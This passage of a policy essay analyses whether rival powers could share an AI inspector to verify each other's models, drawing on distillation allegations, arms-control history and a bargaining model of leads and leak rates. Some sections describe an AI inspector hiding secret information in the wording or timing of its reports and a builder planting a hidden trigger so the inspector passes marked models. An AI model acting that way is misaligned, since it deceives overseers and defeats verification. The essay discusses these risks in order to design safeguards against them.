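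The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The six had allegedly made millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), which summarises the advisory.

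In addition to the alleged distillation, the agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse software for its own internal work. A party allowed to question a capable inspector could likewise get useful work from it without training anything.

Rozen and Vicens (2026) report in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* that the agencies alleged distillation improves China's military and cyberattack capabilities. The article also cites an earlier Reuters report that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of leading American models.

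China's Commerce Ministry called US claims of "malicious" AI distillation groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly in AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also argued that AI companies worldwide, including American ones, commonly use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance in technology.

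Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, and the American agencies also accept that distillation has legitimate uses. They object to companies distilling a competitor's models without permission and on a very large scale.

### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

The American agencies claim that distillation is the core of the six companies' AI development. Anthropic makes a weaker claim, that the advances of the companies it accused depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The Chinese government denies that the campaigns took place and that the companies depend on distillation.

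The strongest evidence for the American view is the scale of the alleged campaigns and the effort behind them. A company is unlikely to generate 13 million exchanges with a rival's model unless it expects to benefit. The experiments also show that even a small set of good answers can make a large difference. The agencies add that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

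Volume is a poor measure of benefit. DeepSeek used 800,000 of its own examples to train its small distilled models, more than five times the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it, but the s1 experiment needed only 1,000. Outsiders can't work out how much the answers contributed to a model without knowing which ones went into it and what the model could do before and after.

DeepSeek's own training results, however, are some evidence that a model can learn to reason better without a teacher's reasoning. DeepSeek reports that its R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning alone. That stage used no teacher's reasoning, and rewards depended only on whether answers were correct and properly formatted. This evidence is inconclusive because R1-Zero started from DeepSeek's V3 model, and the American agencies allege that the company used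 distilled data for V3 too.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out. The list therefore can't be a straightforward account of how the original R1 was made, though the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Everyone making these claims has an interest in them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and argues that the problem strengthens the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese government has an interest in showing that its companies succeeded on their own. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes distillation campaigns to seven China-based laboratories, but that neither its figures nor the agencies' measure how much distillation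 has contributed to China's wider AI sector.

Distillation probably helped these companies by an amount that nobody outside them can measure. A party designing a shared inspector doesn't need to know the exact amount. It only needs to know that answers can transfer ability, which the experiments show for small models, and that the leader believes its rival will try. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent apparently believes both that China distils American models and that this will keep it behind. Broadband Breakfast quotes him as saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us". A leader who held that view might tolerate some distillation, but probably not of its best inspector.

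### How much text is enough

One way to stop an inspector from leaking is to limit how much data may leave the trusted cluster. Whether this works depends on the size of what the leader wants to protect. A single pass or fail result takes only one bit, the smallest unit of data.

| Output | Assumption | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts | 1 bit each | 1,000 |
| A 2,000-word report | 6 characters a word, including the space; 8 bits a character | 96,000 |
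| 1,000 long answers | 8,793 tokens each; 4 characters a token | About 280 million |
| The weights of a trillion-parameter model | 8 bits a parameter | 8 trillion |

The answer length comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, whose model used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem in a set of mathematics competitions. The other assumptions are round numbers. Ordinary compression would make the report and the answers several times smaller, so the table somewhat overstates how much space they need.

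The weights are about 28,000 times as large as the 1,000 answers. Suppose the parties allow one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, to leave the cluster each year. Smuggling out the weights would then take 1,000 years, but a single year's allowance would fit 28 sets of 1,000 long answers, and s1 needed only one set. Even a billion tokens of text, at four characters a token, takes up 4 gigabytes, or 0.4% of the size of the weights.

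An output limit tight enough to protect the weights may still let through plenty of text to distil from. The limit has to be far lower to prevent distillation as well. A single 2,000-word report is much safer, because it has room for only about a third of one long answer. A thousand verdicts take up almost no room, which is the main attraction of designs that release only verdicts.

However, verdicts can be useful for training if there are enough of them, even though they take up little space. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, so about 5.3 million answers had to be graded, each with only a mark for correctness and a mark for format. Simple software could do this because the problems had known solutions, but a capable inspector could judge work that has no answer key. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek did something similar by having Claude grade answers against a set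 of criteria. A thousand verdicts on the leader's models would be of little use for training, but millions of verdicts on outputs the lagging party chose itself could be valuable, while taking up less than two megabytes in total.

The lagging party also has a legitimate reason to want more than the inspector's verdicts. Before trusting an inspector it didn't build, it will want to test the inspector on models with planted flaws and read the inspector's reasoning to see whether it found the flaws or guessed. AuditBench has 56 such models. Running the inspector 20 times on each would produce 1,120 transcripts, slightly more than the number of examples in s1. Reading those transcripts may be the best way to find out whether the inspector is any good, but they would also give the lagging party worked examples of how to audit an AI system.

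## What an inspection reveals about the leader's methods

The leader can lose know-how even if nobody ever copies or questions the inspector. The leader's submission includes its training code and data, which contain much of what a rival would want to learn, and know-how takes up far less space than a model. To make cheating harder, Baker and colleagues propose a check on training code that could require the rule for updating the weights to fit in fewer than 10,000 characters of Python code. A 2,000-word inspection report has about 12,000 characters, so it could contain a complete update rule.

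### From full records to a single yes or no

An intermediate result is anything the inspector finds before it reaches a verdict, such as a score on one test or a suspicious line of code. The parties can choose how many of these results the auditors see, but Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could leak algorithms or small amounts of data.

The levels below follow their paper and range from unlimited results to a single yes or no. The last column is an inference about what human auditors outside the cluster would lose at each step.

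| What the auditors receive | What the leader may give away | What the auditors lose compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited intermediate results | Code, data and possibly the weights | Nothing |
| A fixed allowance of some kilobytes, such as a short report with reasons | Algorithms or small amounts of data | The raw records, so they can't check the report against them |
| A list of the parts of the declaration that need a closer look | Which parts are unusual | The reasons, so they can't tell a serious problem from a harmless oddity |
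| One yes or no | Whether the leader passed | The location of the problem, so they don't know what to investigate next |

Losing the raw records can make an audit much less effective. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, auditors would have missed two of the three saboteurs if they had seen only the automated report and not the conversations behind it.

The inspector's reasons for failing a model are hard to share safely because an explanation detailed enough to check may also let a rival copy the leader's methods. Suppose a model fails because it learned forbidden laboratory skills from practice problems that an earlier model wrote and graded. An explanation would tell the lagging party about the violation and also about a training method that works. The inspector could explain its decision only to the leader, which already knows its own methods. But the leader could use the explanation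 to prepare for the next inspection, and the lagging party would have to decide whether to accuse a rival of cheating based only on an unexplained "no".

Baker and colleagues suggest starting with little information and asking for more only when a result is ambiguous. The inspecting side could first request clarification, then test the suspicious area more intensively. If that failed, the two sides could agree to let the tests output more information, or let people examine the declaration directly. The leader's own employees would go first, and in the most intrusive case the inspecting side's staff would read the leader's code. This would protect the leader in routine inspections, but a lagging party that wanted know-how would have an incentive to find the results ambiguous.

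Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the lagging party chooses the questions. It could write a test that the model passes only if more than half its training data came from other models, and present this as a compliance check. Twenty well-chosen answers could single out one training recipe among about a million. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting what tests can do, for example by letting them run the model but not read individual weights. The lagging party could also show the leader more of its tests, though that would make it easier for the leader to cheat on them.

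### Hidden messages in treaty data

A short message can carry more information than it appears to. In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have needed proof that the Americans had not forged the monitoring data, so each message would carry a digital signature. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, found that the signatures could hide a second message, as he recounts in *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998).

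A signature can carry hidden information when a message has more than one valid signature. Whoever designs the signing equipment can have it choose among the valid signatures according to a secret code. Anyone without the code sees only an authentic message. If each message had 1,024 valid signatures, the choice could carry ten hidden bits, enough to identify one of 1,000 silos.

An AI inspector would have more secrets to pass on, because it reads the leader's code and data. It would also have more ways to hide them, because it could encode them in the wording of almost any sentence in a written report. The timing of its verdict could also carry a few bits of information. The risk to the leader would be greatest if the lagging party had built or secretly altered the inspector.

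Baker and colleagues recommend that the leader check the content, as well as the amount, of what leaves the trusted cluster. If the leader knows which tests will run, it may be able to work out part of the output in advance and look for anything extra.

### What the inspector remembers and how it tests

An inspector that examined each of the leader's new models would probably do better if it kept notes, much as one auditor in the tests by Slater and colleagues did better with records of its target's past behaviour. But notes on several generations of models would also show what the leader changed each time and which changes helped. Finished weights reveal little of this, so the notes could be valuable even to a rival that already had a copy of one model.

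The notes could leak if the same inspector later examined the lagging party's models, or if the lagging party questioned it about its work. Erasing the inspector's memory after each inspection would prevent this, but it would then have to start afresh every time. Erasure would be less effective if the parties had also trained the inspector on past inspections, because some of what it learned would then be in its weights.

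The tests can be sensitive too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper, points out that in an evaluation the developer needs to protect its weights and the evaluator its prompts. If the leader had supplied the tests, they would contain some of its know-how about getting the best performance out of a model.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Such techniques help evaluators measure the most a model can do, but developers have also built this instruction into some reasoning models. A developer that wanted a model with a dangerous skill could also use tests for that skill to measure progress.

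### Which research rivals could share

If the two sides built the inspector together, their researchers would also learn from each other. Bucknall and colleagues mention the joint ventures that American firms set up in China, which significantly boosted the country's technology industry. Knowledge also flowed out of China. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia introduced deep residual networks, a way of building neural networks that greatly advanced the field.

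The paper considers four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could improve the rival's capabilities relative to one's own.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a shared system.

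Bucknall and colleagues then assess four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | What the work involves | Main concerns | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Methods for confirming claims about AI systems, data or computing | Details of hardware and security; backdoors that let a party fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Written standards and best practices | States may shape standards to suit themselves | Less challenging |
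| Infrastructure | Shared computers and research software | Rivals may put it to other uses or tamper with it | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Methods for measuring what models can do | Techniques for improving performance; sensitive knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks; access to models | More challenging |

Protocols do well because they mostly record what all parties already know. Verification mechanisms have a similar advantage, since they can confirm a claim that the parties already know about, such as how much computing a training run used, without revealing anything new. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory using certified sensors with a fixed resolution. To guard against backdoors, they suggest developing the mechanisms in the open and paying people to find flaws.

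The paper doesn't identify the best areas for cooperation or weigh their benefits, and it explicitly does not advise against working on infrastructure or evaluations. It mostly assesses joint research, which is safer than letting a rival inspect an unreleased model.

### When safety data is also development data

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, notes that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for AI development (The Economist, *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, 2026). This is a reason to doubt how safe verification is.

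An inspector looking for a model's hidden aims would want to read its raw reasoning, which a competitor would want to train on. For example, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, it said the raw reasoning could help developers monitor the model for signs of manipulation. It also decided not to show that reasoning to users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

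Even the amount of computing used to train a model could be useful to a rival that also knew how capable the model was. If the model had used a tenth of the expected computing, the rival would learn that a much more efficient training method existed. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for confirming the amount probably have little effect on frontier capabilities, which seems right, so the risk lies in the figure itself.

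Ding's objection is strongest when the inspector has to discover something. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish assessment (finding out what data a model trained on) from verification (confirming a claim that it trained on a particular dataset). The imagined inspector does both, and much of its work falls under evaluations, one of the two areas they consider more challenging. Their favourable view of verification therefore applies better to the simpler checks than to those that need a strong AI inspector.

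The Economist describes a way around the objection: both countries agree on how to test models, but each keeps its results private. This could improve safety testing in each country, but neither would learn whether the other had complied. The article reports that some people in China worry sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain Chinese technology, so the lagging party may have secrets to protect too.

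### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear verification offers a more hopeful precedent. In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began studying how a state without nuclear weapons could help verify that another state had dismantled a warhead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United Kingdom to help Norway make nuclear weapons, so the inspectors had to check the dismantlement without learning how to design a warhead.

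The two countries rehearsed inspections with mock weapons. In the first exercise they swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed state, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. They also developed an information barrier, a radiation detector that analyses its measurements internally and shows only a green or red light, so that inspectors don't see detailed readings that might reveal something about a warhead's design.

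This design works because the two sides can agree in advance on what to measure and what counts as a pass, and because the device is simple enough for both to examine closely. Some AI checks are similar, such as comparing a re-run segment of training with the declared result. But nobody can write down in advance what a hidden aim will look like, and an inspector clever enough to find one would be much harder to examine than a detector. The exercises involved two allies and no real warhead, so they are weak evidence that rivals would accept the result.

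### What a rival learns from the bare news

Even a perfect information barrier has to let the inspection's result through, and the result may itself be useful to the rival. A developer that knows a capability is possible can commit money and chips to achieving it with less fear of a dead end.

The release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 seems to show how quickly a rival can follow. OpenAI reported that the model became more accurate with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it did not publish the full training method. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. On DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as the full version of o1.

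OpenAI's news may well have helped DeepSeek by suggesting that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the cost. But it was far from a complete recipe, and DeepSeek still had to work through its own failed approaches.

DeepSeek may also have already had most of what it needed to build R1. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes China's AI companies as inventive and talented, but argues that they could not keep up without American help.

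Distillation is another possible explanation. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reports that companies have named it a leading factor in China's rapid catch-up, but the article's example is Kimi K3, a much later model. Hiding o1's raw reasoning would have made o1 harder to distil, though DeepSeek could still have learned from its final answers or from other American models.

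OpenAI's real lead in this kind of training was probably longer than the 130 days between the releases, because it had to develop and test o1-preview before releasing it. In the meantime, other companies could have picked up hints from former employees, published research and informal conversations.

This one case therefore cannot show how much the news helped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* provides a rough upper limit on how much such news might help today. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. That difference of about seven months includes the benefit of distillation, published techniques and efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, so the bare news that something works would account for only part of it.

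If an inspection showed that the leader's unreleased model could help with biological weapons, the lagging party would learn early that a model can have that capability and that the leader had reached it with the chips and methods available at the time. If the leader had planned to release the model a few weeks later, the rival would find out only those few weeks sooner. But if the leader kept its best models for internal use, the rival might otherwise have taken much longer to find out.

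## How the lead fixes the inspector level each side can accept

A leader will tolerate some loss of capability and know-how if the agreement is worth enough to it. How much it has to tolerate depends largely on its lead. The longer the lead, the more an inspector able to audit the leader's models exceeds anything the lagging party has. No one appears to have published a model of this trade-off for AI inspectors, but political scientists have studied a similar one in arms control.

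### Enough monitoring, but not too much

Arms races are expensive, and an agreement to stop one could leave both sides better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom make one. A state could calm its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting in the rival's inspectors, but states often refuse because inspectors who come to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base they are visiting.

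In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but the monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement (the security requirement). If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the security requirement allows, no agreement is possible.

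The minimum comes from comparing what a cheater risks with what it might gain. With some letters changed, the arming side has no reason to cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − a

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. Success is obvious to everyone in this model, so the term in square brackets is the total chance that the cheating is discovered. S is the value the agreement creates, which is the most the cheater can lose. G is the cheater's gain from the new weapons compared with being punished, a is the cost of trying, and δ slightly discounts the next period.

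Monitoring has to be better when cheating would work faster or gain the cheater more. The lowest acceptable level for an AI inspector therefore depends on the stakes as well as the technology. An inspector that catches half of all violations might be good enough for a mild limit, but not for a ban on models that could help make a biological weapon.

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This obstruction then looked like evidence of hidden weapons.

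The trade-off is worst when the banned item is small, quick to make, similar to permitted items, or close to other secrets. AI models have most of these features. Weights are easy to copy, and a developer keeps them on the same computers as its other valuable work.

### A model with a floor and a ceiling

The bargaining model below is an original illustration, not a published result. It borrows the idea of a minimum and a maximum from Coe and Vaynman and applies it to the inspector's capability instead of the amount of monitoring.

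All AI systems sit on one scale, measured in months. A system's place on the scale is the date when the leader first had a system that good.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| L | The leader's best system | Varies |
| F | The best system the lagging party can already run | Varies |
| c | The inspector | The parties choose it |
| g | The largest gap at which the audit still works | 2 months |
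| k | The leak rate, or the share of the inspector's extra capability that the lagging party ends up with | 0 to 1 |
| v | The cost to the leader of each month of capability transferred | 1 |
| B | The leader's net benefit from the agreement, before subtracting the cost of any transfer | 1 |

The values of g, v and B are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. With these values, the agreement is worth as much to the leader as one month of its lead.

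The inspector can trail the leader's best system by no more than g, so the floor is L − g. The ceiling takes one more step. An inspector above F has c − F months of capability that the lagging party lacks. The lagging party ends up with k(c − F) of them, which costs the leader kv(c − F). The leader accepts this if the cost is no greater than B, so its ceiling is

c ≤ F + B/(kv)

An inspector that both works and is acceptable to the leader exists only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. Rearranging gives the longest lead that the agreement can bear:

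L − F ≤ g + B/(kv)

Suppose the lead is five months, with F at month 0 and L at month 5. The floor is then month 3. If everything leaks (k = 1), the ceiling is month 1, below the floor, so no inspector is acceptable. If a quarter leaks (k = 0.25), the ceiling rises to month 4, and any inspector between months 3 and 4 is acceptable.

With these values, the agreement can tolerate a lead of up to three months at k = 1, six months at k = 0.25 and 12 months at k = 0.1. If nothing leaks, the length of the lead doesn't matter to the leader. Small reductions in the leak rate can be as useful as better auditing. Cutting k from 0.25 to 0.2 extends the longest tolerable lead by a month, the same as adding a month to the workable gap.

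The formula includes only the inspector's own capability. If an inspection also reveals some of the leader's know-how, that loss reduces B. At k = 0.25, halving B would shorten the longest lead from six months to four.

If B is zero or negative, the leader has no reason to sign, even if its rival already has the inspector. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this could happen with an agreement in which the United States and China warn each other of large training runs. Both might want the agreement if neither expects a small lead to last. But if a large lead could bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would have no incentive to take part.

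### Why a rival's gain counts as a loss

A leader whose rival copies an inspector is worse off by v, even though it still has every system it had before. Part of v is direct harm, since the rival could use the copy to attack the leader's computers. The rest comes from the leader caring about its position relative to its rival.

International relations scholars have long argued about how much this matters. In 1988 Joseph Grieco argued that states may turn down an agreement that benefits them if it benefits a partner more. He expressed a state's satisfaction as its own payoff minus a factor times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own. The factor measures how sensitive the state is to such gaps, and v plays roughly the same role in the bargaining model.

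Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that worries about relative gains greatly hinder cooperation mainly when only two states matter. With more states, a state that falls a little behind its partner may still pull ahead of everyone else. This argument is good in general but less reassuring about AI, because the strongest models come mostly from two countries.

Bucknall and colleagues note that a state may be unwilling to cooperate even if its lead is only perceived. A government that wrongly believes it is far ahead would insist on capping the inspector's capability at a low level to protect an advantage it does not have.

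### How long the lead is

Most published measurements compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones. Open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for F because any lagging party with enough chips can run them, and the strongest recent ones are mostly Chinese.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the two groups using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025. Requiring the open-weight model to have a higher estimated score than the model it was catching up with raised the lag to six months. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

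AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range partly reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

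The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. An earlier CAISI test put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

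Two later estimates of the lag are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months on cyber capabilities in October. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter controls on renting chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation. The nine-month figure is a press estimate of where the gap is heading, so it deserves less weight than the tests.

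The last column of the table shows the highest leak rate at which the leader would still accept a working inspector, given the illustrative values of g, B and v.

| Estimate | Lead in months | Highest acceptable leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | 0.50, or 0.25 |
| AISI, cyber, July 2026 | 4 to 7 | 0.50 to 0.20 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, general capability | 6 | 0.25 |
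| CAISI, GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 | 0.50 |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI on DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 0.25 to 0.20 |
| Tom's Hardware, possible gap, November 2026 | Up to 9 | 0.14 |

With these values, a leader would refuse to hand over a full copy of the inspector (k = 1) at any of these leads, because it would accept that only with a lead of three months or less. It would accept a leak of a quarter at the shorter leads but not at the longer ones. The exact thresholds mean little because they depend on invented values. If the leader valued the agreement as much as seven months of its lead, for example, it would accept even a full leak at a nine-month lead.

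### Why the true lead is probably longer

The published figures use models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If the open-weight models are four months behind the leader's latest release, and the leader finished a better system three months after that release but kept it private, the lead is about seven months.

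The lagging party may have private models too, which would shorten the lead again. If both sides' private models are equally far ahead of their public ones, the two effects cancel out. But the imagined inspection happens before the leader releases its model widely, so L has to include the leader's unreleased systems even if outsiders can't measure them.

Estimates of the gap also depend on the choice of tests. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch AI's figure from four months to nearly eight. But it notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap if outside hosting services run the open models badly.

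GLM-5.2 is an example of the problem. Its developer placed its coding ability roughly between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished software test. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 looked about level with leading American models on the tests its developer chose to report, but CAISI found it behind them on a set of tests chosen in advance.

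CAISI's choices also affect the result. Interconnects argues that a few of CAISI's tests have a huge effect on the overall gap, and that both CAISI and Epoch AI run models in simple, standard set-ups instead of the programming tools those models were trained to use.

### Making the lead longer to make slowing down easier

Some Americans want to lengthen the lead so that their country can slow down without falling behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down.

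A longer lead may well give the leader more room to slow down on its own, but it makes a shared inspector harder to agree on, because the floor moves further above what the lagging party already has. If the lead grew from six months to nine, with k still at 0.25, B would have to rise from 1 to 1.75 before the leader would accept a working inspector. The extra room might make the agreement more valuable to the leader, or it might make the leader think it needs no agreement.

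Qian also asked how far ahead would be enough, and no one she spoke to seemed to have a clear answer. She argues that the desired lead depends more on how threatening China seems than on test results. If so, v could stay high no matter how long the lead became.

### What the lagging party will accept

The lagging party also has a ceiling on the inspector level it can accept, even though it would gain capability from a strong inspector. One reason is that the inspector may find its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman report that Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would expose shortcomings in its forces. A lagging party might similarly fear an inspector that could find security flaws in its models or show its rival exactly how far behind it was.

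Using a separate, weaker inspector for the lagging party's models would remove most of this problem.

A harder problem is that the inspector could contain a hidden function. Its builder could train it to pass any model whose files contain a secret marker. The inspector would work perfectly on every trial the lagging party ran, because the lagging party would not know the marker. If the inspector also examined the lagging party's models, the builder could train it to overlook a dangerous flaw in them or to hide stolen details in its reports.

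To rule this out, the lagging party has to audit the inspector, and it faces the same capability gap as before. If its best auditor is F and an audit works across a gap of g, it can check an inspector no stronger than F + g. But the inspector has to be at least L − g to audit the leader. The lagging party can therefore trust a working inspector only if

L − F ≤ 2g

If g is two months, the longest lead is four months. The leak rate does not appear in this formula, so the limit would apply even to an inspector that leaked nothing. Reducing the leak rate could make things worse if the leader did it by preventing the lagging party from examining the weights.

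The longest workable lead may be less than four months, because the workable gap for finding hidden aims may be close to zero. If the inspector could check the leader's models across a two-month gap, but the lagging party could find hidden functions only in systems no stronger than its own, the longest lead would be two months, which is shorter than any of the estimates above.

The lagging party might get around this limit in two ways. It could work up to the inspector through a chain of intermediate systems, but the leader would have to supply them, and a flaw missed at any step could compromise the later ones. It could also watch the inspector's training from the beginning, which might reveal a hidden function more easily than studying the finished weights. But it would then learn much about how to train a strong model, which would lower the highest inspector level the leader could accept.

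The same limit applies in reverse if the lagging party builds the inspector, but the leader can meet it much more easily because the system it audits would be weaker than its own.

### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 show that two sides can both want an agreement but disagree about inspections. Instruments could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so someone might have to visit the site. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

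In the bargaining model's terms, the American floor was seven and the Soviet ceiling was three. This is approximate, because both numbers were negotiating positions and the two governments' real limits may have been closer together or further apart. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came directly from the science. For example, both sides of the debate over a ban had a reasonable technical point. Opponents emphasised that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, while supporters emphasised how difficult this would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

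The same could happen to g. Every audit misses something, and an opponent of an AI agreement could treat each new way of hiding a violation as proof that the inspector was too weak. The floor would then rise even if neither side's models changed. Using a stronger inspector would address the objection but also give the lagging party more to gain.

Daley describes a similar spiral for monitoring AI training. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its rival more uncertain, so the rival demands more access. Better AI analysis does not necessarily help, because a system that can detect more violations can also infer more secrets from the same data.

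In the test-ban case, the two governments could still agree on everything that did not need inspections. Rivals in AI could likewise limit only what simple checks can confirm. But such an agreement would not cover hidden aims and some dangerous capabilities, which may be the main reasons for wanting one.

### Where the bargaining model breaks down

The model treats capability as a single scale, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the test. On one set of mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and GPT-5.5 at 100%. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an analyst's estimate that top Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3% on a general benchmark in the autumn of 2026. A percentage gap like this does not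 convert directly into a lead in months.

The two sides of the formula may also need different measures of capability. The floor depends on how well the leader's model can hide a violation, while the ceiling depends on what the lagging party could do with the inspector. An inspector that was excellent at auditing but poor at everything else would avoid much of the conflict between the floor and the ceiling. It is unclear whether anyone could build one, because auditing closely resembles programming, research and cyberattack.

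Estimates of the lead can also change faster than governments negotiate. Until July 2026, American companies and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat two leading American models in a test of front-end coding. A joint British and American evaluation later found Kimi K3 well behind frontier American models on offensive cyber tasks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. By late November, people were talking about a gap of up to nine months. An agreement designed for a four-month lead could become unacceptable to the leader before it took effect.

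Each leak also shrinks the lead. If the lead is six months and the workable gap is two, the first inspector is four months ahead of the lagging party. At a leak rate of 0.25, one month of that advantage leaks and the lead falls to five months. If the two sides otherwise advance at the same speed, the second inspector only has to be three months ahead, and it leaks another three-quarters of a month. After many inspections, the lead approaches two months. A lower leak rate slows this decline but does not stop it.

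The leader would still benefit overall if each inspection gave it a benefit worth one month of lead, because no single inspection shortens its lead by more than that. But if the whole agreement is worth only one month, the leader eventually gives up nearly four months of lead for it. A leader would therefore need to consider the whole series of inspections before accepting the first.

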